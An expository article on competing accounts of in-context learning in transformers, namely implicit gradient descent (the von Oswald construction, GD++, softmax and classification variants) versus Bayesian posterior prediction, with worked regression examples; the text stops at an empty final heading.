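# Claims that transformers carry out gradient descent or Bayesian inference in context

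## Background: learning from examples in the prompt, and five strengths of claim about how it is done

A model learns in context when its predictions on a task improve as its input includes more examples, even though its weights stay the same. Ordinary machine learning changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, through a long series of small corrections. The models best known for in-context learning are transformers, the neural-network architecture behind today's language models.

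Researchers disagree about how this happens. Some hold that a transformer carries out gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, during a single pass over its input. Others hold that it performs Bayesian inference, weighing hypotheses about the task by how well they fit the examples. Still others propose different mechanisms or a mixture. Neither of the two main views has displaced the other. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), for example, presents both as open possibilities and tries to bridge them.

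### Two examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, drew wide attention to learning from examples in the prompt with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. They put some worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by one more input for the model to complete. In a small example from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, a language model given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" continues with "dog". The finished pairs are called context examples, and the unfinished input is called the query. The same format works for numbers. The right continuation of "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6, 5 →" is 10.

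Language models can do far harder numerical problems than that. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave models 50 examples of a random linear function as plain text in the prompt. The function had three input variables, only one of which mattered. Over 100 repetitions, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's flagship model, had a mean absolute error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same examples and 5.32 for a random forest, a general-purpose statistical method. GPT-4's error was much higher than Claude's, at 2.26. The experiment measured how accurate the predictions were, but not how the models arrived at them.

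In a footnote, Brown and colleagues kept the term "in-context learning" neutral between a model that learns a new task on the spot and one that recognizes a task it met in training. The definition is also loose enough to include ordinary least squares, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, since least squares takes a dataset and a new input and returns a prediction. Unlike least squares, which somebody wrote down, the transformer's procedure came out of training, and the dispute is about what that procedure is.

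### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and often whole numerical vectors in small experiments. It turns each token into a vector, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021) call the running total the residual stream. Because layers only add, an intermediate result stays available to later layers until one cancels it. If a transformer runs an algorithm with working variables, the residual stream is the natural place to look for them.

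Attention layers move information between tokens. For every token, learned matrices produce three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" is a vector inside the network and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

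where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' query, key and value vectors and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token early in training. A full transformer alternates attention with small feed-forward networks, called MLPs, which process each token separately.

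Much of the theory concerns a simpler variant, linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax. The output for token $j$ is then, up to a final matrix multiplication,

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q_j),$$

a sum of values weighted by plain dot products. The weights can now be negative and need not add up to one. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, describe this as their only departure from the standard attention layer. It is a considerable one, though. Without the softmax everything is sums and products, which makes exact algebra possible, and a result proved that way does not automatically hold for the attention that language models use.

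### Task-trained and text-pretrained models

A task-trained model is usually small and is trained only on the task. The experimenter draws a random function, computes its value at some random inputs, puts the input-output pairs in a sequence, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each output from the pairs before it. The experimenter repeats this with a new function for each of millions of sequences. A text-pretrained model is a language model, such as GPT-3, that learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. It develops the ability to learn from examples without being explicitly trained to do so.

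*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects to using one name for what task-trained models and language models do. A task-trained model is tested on the same narrow family of tasks it was trained on, and all its training sequences have the same layout, pairs followed by a query. Training on ordinary text guarantees neither condition. The objection matters because most people who ask how in-context learning works want to know about language models, but much of the positive evidence comes from specially designed models. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), lists eleven studies under regression and gradient descent and marks seven as using such models.

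### Linear regression as the test case

The usual task for task-trained models is linear regression, which statisticians understand thoroughly and for which several algorithms have exact formulas. A hidden vector $w$ of length $d$ produces each output as $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$, sometimes with random noise on top. From $n$ context examples the learner must predict the output for a query $x_q$. The squared-error loss measures how badly a guess at $w$ fits the examples:

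$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^{\top}x_i-y_i\right)^2.$$

Gradient descent starts from some guess and moves it a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size (or learning rate) $\eta$, one step is

$$w' = w-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^{\top}x_i-y_i\right)x_i.$$

In the earlier example (1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6, with the query 5), one step of gradient descent from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$ gives $w\approx0.93$ and a prediction of about 4.7. A second step gives $w\approx1.43$ and a prediction of about 7.2, and further steps approach $w=2$ and a prediction of 10. When the weights start at zero, the prediction after one step is $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x_q)$. This is a sum of outputs weighted by dot products, which is also the form of linear self-attention, and the argument that transformers carry out gradient descent in context starts from this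 similarity.

Ordinary least squares goes to the minimum of the loss directly. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ collects the outputs, the solution is $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the convention is to take the shortest. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the estimate toward zero:

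$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

In the example $\lambda=1$ gives $w\approx1.87$ and a prediction of 9.3.

A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability for each possible $w$ before any example arrives, and updates it on the examples $D$ to get a posterior. To predict, one lets every possible $w$ make its own prediction and averages these, each weighted by the probability of that $w$ given the examples. The result is the posterior predictive, which *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) offers as the analogue of in-context prediction:

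$$p(y\mid x_q,D)=\int p(y\mid x_q,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

The single-number answer that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of this distribution. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use a standard consequence of this. If the entries of $w$ are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then the Bayesian answer is the ridge prediction with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. As the noise variance goes to zero, this becomes the least-squares prediction. Gradient descent also reaches the least-squares prediction if it starts from zero and runs long enough. The two rival accounts can therefore give the same final answer in the field's most common test case, and an experiment that checks only that answer cannot distinguish them.

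### The observation that started the debate

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights on linear regression in 20 dimensions, with no text. Each prompt had a new $w$ and new inputs, all drawn from a standard Gaussian, and no noise. They divided the squared error by 20, so a model that always answers zero has an error of about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 context examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to least squares, the best possible method here, which has an error of 0 from the twentieth example on because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns.

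Memorizing weight vectors from training does not explain the result. The model saw about 32 million of them, and the experimenters calculated that predicting with the closest match would still leave an error of about 0.2. Models trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the original, although the closest match would then leave an error of 0.5.

Two simple shortcuts also fail, doing far worse than the transformer. One averages the outputs of the nearest context examples. The other averages the products $y_ix_i$ and uses the result as its estimate of $w$, which amounts to a single gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$. The transformer's 12 layers therefore do much more than one such step.

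With fewer than 20 examples, the data do not determine $w$, so two methods with the same error could still make different predictions. In this case, Garg and colleagues held the context examples fixed and measured how the model's prediction changed as the query changed. The direction of change aligned almost perfectly with the part of the true $w$ that the examples determine, which is also what the shortest least-squares solution gives.

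The resemblance has limits. When the experimenters tripled the size of the inputs, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Tripling $w$ instead raised it only to 0.028. Least squares would have had no error in either case. Some of the tasks also have no obvious textbook method. On random decision trees, a transformer trained for that task reached an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it was given only the signs of the inputs, the only feature that mattered. The experimenters called it "still open" whether language models do anything comparable.

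### Five strengths of claim

The sentence "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean several things, and some apparent disagreements are between people defending different meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the most important distinction. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal steps. For in-context learning, it helps to divide the claims more finely, roughly from weakest to strongest.

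1. The output claim: over a stated range of prompts, the model predicts what the algorithm predicts. The evidence is a direct comparison. Akyürek and colleagues, for instance, average the squared difference between the two predictions over many random datasets. The comparison tells something only where rival algorithms disagree, which is why they pay special attention to prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

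2. The existence claim: some setting of a transformer's weights would run the algorithm. This needs a proof, usually a construction, meaning a set of weights that somebody writes out by hand. It concerns what the architecture can express. No trained model need ever have those weights.

3. The training claim: training does arrive at such weights, or at internal states that contain the algorithm's variables. One can compare the learned weights with the construction, or train a probe, a small model that tries to read a quantity such as the current estimate of $w$ from the network's activations. von Oswald and colleagues pressed this point against the construction of Akyürek and colleagues, saying it was not clear that optimization finds it. A successful probe shows that the information is present. The network may still make no use of it.

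4. The causal claim: those parts produce the output. This takes an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two basic tests: remove a component and see whether the behavior disappears, or copy its activation from one run into another and see whether the behavior appears. For a named algorithm the demand is stricter. If some activations stand for $w$, then changing them should change the prediction to the one that the algorithm would make with the changed $w$.

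5. The text-model claim: all this holds in text-pretrained models too. Here the output comparisons, the search for variables and the interventions have to be done again on a language model, with tasks in ordinary language as well as numbers.

The training claim and the causal claim together are usually called a mechanistic claim. Even good causal evidence may fit more than one algorithm. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different algorithms passed tests of causal alignment with the same network. An intervention result that fits gradient descent is therefore stronger evidence when a rival algorithm has failed the same test.

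The five claims also do not form a strict order of strength. A proof that suitable weights exist implies nothing about the outputs of any trained model, and a trained model can match an algorithm's outputs in a quite different way. Shen and colleagues say the literature makes an unsupported move from "there exist weights" to "any weights that result from pretraining". Their version of the text-model claim covers every pretrained transformer and every well-defined task, so one counterexample would refute it. A defender of gradient descent could limit the claim to some models and tasks, but would then have to say which ones.

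## The case for gradient descent

von Oswald and colleagues put the view in its boldest form. When a transformer learns to predict the later items of a sequence from the earlier ones, they propose, it comes to build a loss function out of the examples in its context and to lower that loss by gradient descent as the input passes through its layers. They call such a transformer a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. They suspect that language models learn in context by similar means, though they expect their own results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Those results concern small models trained on regression, most of them with linear self-attention.

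Gradient descent changes a weight vector $w$, but a forward pass changes only the token vectors, and none of these has an obvious place for $w$. In the construction of Akyürek and colleagues, a single step takes several layers, including MLPs. Von Oswald and colleagues need only one attention layer for a step, because their construction keeps $w$ fixed and changes the data.

### A gradient step as a change to the data

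Let $\Delta w$ be the change that one gradient step makes to the weights. After the step, the error on example $i$ is $(w+\Delta w)^{\top}x_i-y_i$. Regrouping the terms gives

$$w^{\top}x_i-\left(y_i-\Delta w^{\top}x_i\right).$$

This is the error that the old weights would make if the target were smaller by $\Delta w^{\top}x_i$. A procedure that cannot touch $w$ can therefore still carry out the step, by subtracting $\Delta w^{\top}x_i$ from every target. By the formula for a gradient step, the amount to subtract from target $j$ is

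$$\Delta w^{\top}x_j=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-w^{\top}x_i\right)\left(x_i^{\top}x_j\right),$$

a sum over the examples in which a number belonging to example $i$ multiplies a dot product. Linear self-attention computes sums of exactly this kind.

Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues gives weights that do it. Each context example is one token, $(x_j,y_j)$. The query token holds $x_q$ and, in the slot for the output, $-w_0^{\top}x_q$, where $w_0$ is the starting weight vector. For a single output number, the matrices are

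$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ w_0^{\top}&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{n}I .$$

The key and query matrices zero out the output slot, so the dot products use only the inputs. The value matrix computes $w_0^{\top}x_i-y_i$, the current error on example $i$, and writes it in the output slot. Only the context tokens supply keys and values. The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the attention result by $\eta/n$ before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The layer therefore adds $-\Delta w^{\top}x_j$ to the output slot of each token $j$. The query's slot goes from $-w_0^{\top}x_q$ to $-(w_0+\Delta w)^{\top}x_q$, and multiplying by $-1$ at the end gives the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step.

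For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), one gradient step from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 1/3, so that $\eta/n$ is 1/6, gives a weight of $\frac16(2\cdot1+3\cdot2)=\frac43$. For the query 3, this weight gives a prediction of 4. The attention layer gets the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies each example's output by the dot product of its input with the query, adds up the results and scales the sum by $\eta/n$: $\frac16(2\cdot1\cdot3+3\cdot2\cdot3)=4$.

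The context targets change at the same time, from 2 to 2/3 and from 3 to 1/3, which are the errors that remain when the weight is 4/3. A second, identical layer uses these errors as its targets. It adds $\frac16(\frac23\cdot1\cdot3+\frac13\cdot2\cdot3)=\frac23$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.67, the same as after a second gradient step. Least squares gives 4.8. A stack of $K$ such layers thus runs $K$ steps of gradient descent.

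So far the claim is only that such weights exist. The construction is appealing because it is small enough to compare with a trained layer. The individual weights do not have to match, because the output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, and a scale factor can move from one product to the other without changing the output.

### What one trained layer learns

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions. The inputs were uniform between −1 and 1, each prompt had its own weight vector from a standard Gaussian, and there was no noise. The training loss counted only the prediction for the query. For comparison they used the constructed layer with $w_0=0$, which has one free number, the learning rate, and picked the rate with the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

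On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers made almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input, also agreed almost perfectly in direction and length. Because both layers are linear in the query, each derivative is the weight vector that the layer has in effect inferred from the examples, so comparing the two vectors covers every possible query.

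Two layers could compute the same function in different ways, so the experimenters also compared the weights themselves. After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. Averaging two networks that solve a task in different ways would usually increase the loss. The match is also visible in plots of the weight matrices.

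They then tested the layer outside its training conditions. With larger inputs, larger weight vectors, or inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, its error rose along with gradient descent's. Both did badly on larger inputs because a learning rate tuned for the range from −1 to 1 is too high for the steeper losses that large inputs produce. This shared failure is more informative than a shared success, since any good method for linear regression would have handled the larger inputs.

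Finally, they applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single application. The loss quickly diverged for both the layer and gradient descent. When they scaled every update by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 rounds, and their loss curves coincided.

The agreement depends on how varied the training tasks are. When training cycled through a fixed set of tasks, agreement was almost perfect with more than about 2,000 tasks but failed with very few.

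### How little else a single linear layer could do

These results all support the training claim for one layer, but a sceptic could accept them and still find them unsurprising. A linear attention layer can compute little except sums weighted by dot products, and one gradient step from zero is such a sum, so a layer trained on linear regression is almost certain to learn it.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that, for a transformer with one layer, one head and linear attention, every setting of the model's weights that minimizes the expected training loss gives the same prediction as one gradient step from zero. That prediction is $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^{\top}x_q$, with a particular learning rate $\eta$. The proof assumes that the inputs and the regression weight vectors are drawn from standard Gaussians and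 that the outputs have Gaussian noise.

The proof uses two symmetries. At the query, the layer can only output sums of products in which $y_i$ appears once, twice or not at all. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the products with $y_i$ twice or not at all carry no information about the sign of the answer and can only add error. The remaining terms have the form $\sum_i y_i\,x_i^{\top}A\,x_q$ for some matrix $A$. A standard Gaussian is also the same in every direction, so the best $A$ must treat all directions alike, which makes it a multiple of the identity and leaves only that multiple for training to find.

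*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the best learning rate for a single step on noiseless data. For the averaged loss used here, that rate is $n/(n+d+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best single step leaves an error of 21/61, or about 0.34. On the same scale, the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006.

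A further theorem by Mahankali and colleagues shows the architecture's role more clearly. They replaced the linear target with a random nonlinear function, such as a deep neural network with random Gaussian weights, and required only that the distribution of functions stay the same under rotation of the inputs and under a change of sign. For this wide range of tasks, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on *linear* regression, even though linear regression is now the wrong model of the data.

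The same formula has a rival description as kernel smoothing, the statistical term for a sum of outputs weighted by each example's similarity to the query. Kernel smoothing involves no loss and no gradient. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent when the starting weight is zero. They reply that the equivalence arises only from looking at a single layer, since several layers can successively correct the remaining errors, as repeated gradient steps do.

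The one-layer result therefore shows that training finds the optimum, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that it does so under gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The one-layer result does not show that transformers learn gradient descent rather than other plausible algorithms, because a single linear layer can't implement those alternatives.

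Changing the distribution of the inputs changes the learned step in a telling way. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer carries out preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix multiplies the gradient so that different directions get different step sizes. Mahankali and colleagues assume inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and weight vectors with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the matrix is then $\Sigma^{-1}$. Ahn and colleagues keep the weight vectors standard Gaussian and find a factor of

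$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

for a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$. With two directions of variance 4 and 1 and ten examples, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63. With many examples they approach 1/4 and 1. The second term in the denominator makes the layer more cautious when examples are few. Because this matrix sits in the model's weights, the layer applies it to every prompt, including prompts whose inputs vary in quite different directions.

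### Deeper models and GD++

The plain version of the hypothesis fails for models with more layers. von Oswald and colleagues trained one model that applies a single linear attention layer twice and another with five separate layers. These outperformed two and five steps of gradient descent, respectively. Early in training, the models' predictions aligned well with those of gradient descent, but the alignment declined as the models began to outperform it.

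The experimenters found a better fit in a variant that they named GD++. Along with each gradient step, GD++ changes the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow\left(I-\gamma XX^{\top}\right)x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the context inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another, because the step size has to suit the steep one. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $XX^{\top}$ measure the steepness, and the change of inputs turns each $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, steepnesses of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8 and a single step size suits both much better. One attention head can perform the change of inputs and the gradient step together.

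GD++ matched the two-pass model's predictions, sensitivities and behavior on shifted inputs, and averaging its weights with the trained ones again did not hurt performance. The five-layer model also aligned almost perfectly with GD++ once each layer had its own $\eta$ and $\gamma$. But averaging the weights hurt performance in this model, so the evidence for five layers is mostly about outputs. The experimenters left the search for a better correction to future work. The match between deeper models and GD++ also weakened far from the training range.

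It is reasonable to be suspicious of an algorithm that has adjustable parameters and is introduced only after plain gradient descent falls short. Also, if it is better, why does it appear with two layers but not with one?

A layer's change to the inputs affects only the layers after it, so a one-layer transformer cannot gain anything from GD++. In a deeper transformer, the last layer's change to the inputs also has no effect on the prediction, and Ahn and colleagues remark that the training loss does not depend on the part of that layer's weights that makes the change.

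The suspicion about fitted parameters can be partly answered. The experimenters report that they trained $\eta$ and $\gamma$ on the regression tasks, in the same way as the transformer, which is a stricter test than tuning them to match the transformer. There are also only ten of these numbers for a five-layer network, in which each layer has hundreds of weights. In trained two-pass models, the values of $\gamma$ read from the weights were 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples and 0.029 for prompts of 100, which are also close to the values that a separate calculation gave as best for evening out the steepness.

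Ahn and colleagues prove a limited result for deeper models. They show that the best weights for a two-layer network, among weights of a restricted form, carry out two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. Every network of that form performs preconditioned gradient descent whatever values its remaining weights take, so the theorem shows which version of gradient descent is best but not whether gradient descent is better than other algorithms.

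Their result on GD++ allows a looser form, in which a layer can also change the inputs. For standard Gaussian data and any number of layers, they show that the GD++ family contains weights at which the slope of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Such weights need not be at a minimum, and the paper shows that the loss can have several flat points. As evidence that training reaches such weights, the researchers ran experiments with three-layer models in five dimensions. Over five runs, the loss fell almost to zero and the weight matrices took on the predicted pattern, including the preconditioning needed for the uneven inputs.

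These replies make GD++ a good description of small linear models, but they somewhat weaken the original hypothesis. The change of inputs uses information about the curvature of the loss, which plain gradient descent ignores, and von Oswald and colleagues themselves note that it resembles a crude approximation of a matrix inverse. The same formula could also support calling the procedure an approximate direct solution of the regression problem.

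### Softmax, nonlinear tasks and separate tokens

The match is weaker in standard transformers, which use softmax attention. A trained one-head softmax layer has a higher loss than a single gradient step. For small scores $z$, the exponential $e^z$ is roughly $1+z$, so each example gets the dot product that the construction needs plus 1, which adds an unwanted offset that a second head can subtract. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer with two heads, the unwanted entries in the two heads' matrices had opposite signs and nearly cancelled. The loss and the alignment with gradient descent improved greatly, but both remained worse than with linear attention. Layer normalization, another standard component that rescales each token's vector, also worsened both.

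Ahn and colleagues prove a related result for attention with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero. For standard Gaussian data, and with one restriction on the weights, the best single layer has the same pattern of weights as in the linear case. But it computes something different, because examples whose dot product with the query is negative contribute nothing to its output.

Nonlinear tasks need the MLPs, which can turn each input $x$ into features $m(x)$ so that an attention layer can take a gradient step for a linear model on those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, giving ten points from each wave. They trained one model freely and another with its attention weights fixed to the construction, so that only the parts before the attention layer could learn. The two models predicted very similar curves both before and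 after the attention layer's update. Their sensitivities were also closely aligned, though less closely than in the linear case.

The construction also puts each input in the same token as its output, but in text and most other prompts they come one after the other. An attention layer can bring them into one token by copying. The experimenters trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and outputs, and it reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the next token and on no other. They infer that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the gradient step. Training took about ten times as long as before, and it succeeded only with softmax in the first layer. Softmax thus helps with the copying, although it hinders the gradient step.

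### Classification

Language models choose among discrete tokens, so classification resembles their task more closely than regression does. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) placed points on a sphere and labelled each by the nearest of several hidden class vectors. The model saw labelled points and had to classify a new one. Linear attention behaves much as it does in regression. One gradient step from zero on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, scores each class by summing the dot products of its examples with the new point, and a trained linear layer scored classes the same way.

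With softmax attention and inputs of length one, the score of class $c$ becomes

$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}e^{x_i^{\top}x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i}e^{x_i^{\top}x_q/\sigma^2}} .$$

Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as kernel gradient descent, a gradient step for a linear model on features in which the similarity of two points falls with distance at a rate set by $\sigma$. They read the denominator as part of a learning rate that adapts to the context. They chose $c_\eta$ and $\sigma$ by a grid search for the lowest loss, then compared the formula with a trained layer on 512 prompts of 100 points in five classes. The two agreed closely in loss, confidence and the probability given to the correct class. Removing the adaptive rate barely changed the accuracy but raised the loss, because the model could no longer adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the prompt.

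In some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the points farthest from the query and rule out their labels. The experimenters call this strategy elimination and focus their main results on the more common one.

Gradient descent explains less in the softmax case than in the linear one. Ordinary gradient descent fits a function first and then applies it to the query, but here the learning rate depends on the query. The fraction in the formula is also a similarity-weighted vote among the labelled points, which makes it another instance of kernel smoothing. Dragutinović and colleagues concede some of this when they note a flavor of non-parametric methods. Because the model has only one layer, defenders of the gradient descent interpretation cannot reply that deeper models keep correcting their errors.

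Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, do go deeper, and find a task for which softmax is exactly right. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$, each context token holds the product $z_i=y_ix_i$, and the last token holds a running weight vector $\theta$. The loss is $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^{\top}z_i}$. Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

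$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_i\frac{e^{-\theta^{\top}z_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\theta^{\top}z_k}}\,z_i ,$$

which is a softmax average of the context tokens. A single head can compute it without approximation, so $L$ layers carry out $L$ steps of this normalized gradient descent. As layers accumulate, $\theta$ turns toward the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

Zhang and Cao also prove that training can find such a layer. They train it to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, but it converges to the normalized step instead. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square of the dimension. They conclude that transformers may learn algorithms other than the ones they are trained to imitate. A simpler explanation is that the softmax always normalizes, so the layer converges to the closest approximation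 of its target that it can express. The training set-up also assumes much of what is disputed about language models. The layer is trained to match a gradient step, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token, and the multi-layer model repeats one trained layer instead of training all its layers together.

### Causal masks and starting points

Models such as GPT-3 have a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The mask makes no difference in a single layer, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out, because the query comes last and can attend to every token. In a deeper model it breaks the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. In the earlier example, the first token, (1, 2), could attend only to itself, so the first layer would lower its target to 5/3 instead of 2/3. The second layer would then predict 5.17, where two gradient steps give 4.67.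 If the two examples were swapped, it would predict 5.33, although the result of gradient descent on the whole set of examples doesn't depend on their order. The copying layer would also have to change so that each output token copies from its input, because an input token could no longer attend to the output that follows it.

A causal model could still run gradient descent in another way. Zhang and Cao's construction stores the running estimate in the last token. If the free parts of the weight matrices are set to zero, everything this token receives from the others stays the same from layer to layer, so the causal mask doesn't interfere with gradient descent at any depth.

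Most of the results above assume that gradient descent starts from zero, which is sensible when the training tasks' weight vectors are centered on zero. Proposition 1 allows any $w_0$, but the query token's output slot must then already contain $-w_0^{\top}x_q$. In the worked example with $w_0=1$, the slot must hold $-3$. The layer adds $-1.5$, and the prediction is 4.5. With a zero in the slot, as in the experiments, the same layer would give 1.5. Something earlier in the model must therefore supply the initial prediction. Zhang and Cao put the starting vector into the prompt. They also cite work from 2024 in which an attention layer combined with an MLP takes one gradient step from a starting point learned in training, which is a guess about the task before the model sees any examples.

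## The case for Bayesian inference

When a model learns an initial guess about the task in training and then corrects it with the examples in its prompt, that guess is close to a Bayesian prior. The main argument for the Bayesian view, however, starts from the loss that training minimizes and works out which predictions would make that loss as low as possible. It doesn't involve an initial guess or attention layers.

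### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Suppose that for each training sequence, a task $t$ is drawn at random from a distribution $p(t)$ and then generates the examples. Given the context examples $D$ and a query $x$, the model assigns a probability $q(y\mid x,D)$ to every possible output $y$. Its log loss is $-\log q(y\mid x,D)$ for the output that occurs, which is large if the model gave that output a low probability. Language models train on the same loss, with the next token as the output.

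Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give the argument in a few lines. Among all sequences with the same $D$ and $x$, the outputs occur with frequencies $p(y\mid x,D)$. Averaging the loss over these outputs, and then over $D$ and $x$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\mid x,D)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\right].$$

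The first term is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it remains given $D$ and $x$. This term does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs $p(y\mid x,D)$. Since a hidden task generates the data, these probabilities are the posterior predictive, with the distribution of training tasks as the prior.

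Any model that predicts such data well enough must answer approximately as a Bayesian would, even if nobody builds Bayes' rule into it. To predict that well, the network has to be flexible enough to express the posterior predictive, and training has to bring the loss close to its minimum. But because the loss is an average over training sequences, a model can come very close to that minimum and still be badly wrong on a kind of prompt that makes up one in a million of those sequences.

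### One answer, several procedures

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) with the query 3 show how much the argument leaves open. Let the prior on the weight $w$ be a standard normal distribution and let the noise have variance 1. The posterior density of $w$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[w^2+(2-w)^2+(3-2w)^2\right]\right),$$

where the first term in the brackets comes from the prior and the other two from the examples. The bracket equals $6w^2-16w+13$, so the posterior is normal with mean 8/6 and variance 1/6. The prediction for the query is $3\cdot\frac86=4.0$. The full posterior predictive is a normal distribution around 4.0 with variance 2.5, of which 1.5 comes from uncertainty about $w$ and 1 from the noise.

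A program could reach 4.0 by trying thousands of values of $w$, weighting each by its posterior probability and averaging their predictions. It could also use the ridge formula with $\lambda=1$, which gives $w=8/(5+1)$ without considering any others. One plain gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1/3 also gives 4.0, as the constructed attention layer did on these examples.

Some of these procedures give different predictions on other prompts. If the second example is (3, 5), the Bayesian prediction is $3\cdot\frac{17}{11}\approx4.6$, while the same gradient step gives $3\cdot\frac{17}{6}=8.5$ because its step size doesn't adapt to the larger input. The weighted average and the ridge formula, however, agree on every prompt. The loss argument determines what a well-trained model outputs on typical prompts, but a model with those outputs could be using either procedure.

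### A hidden concept behind each document

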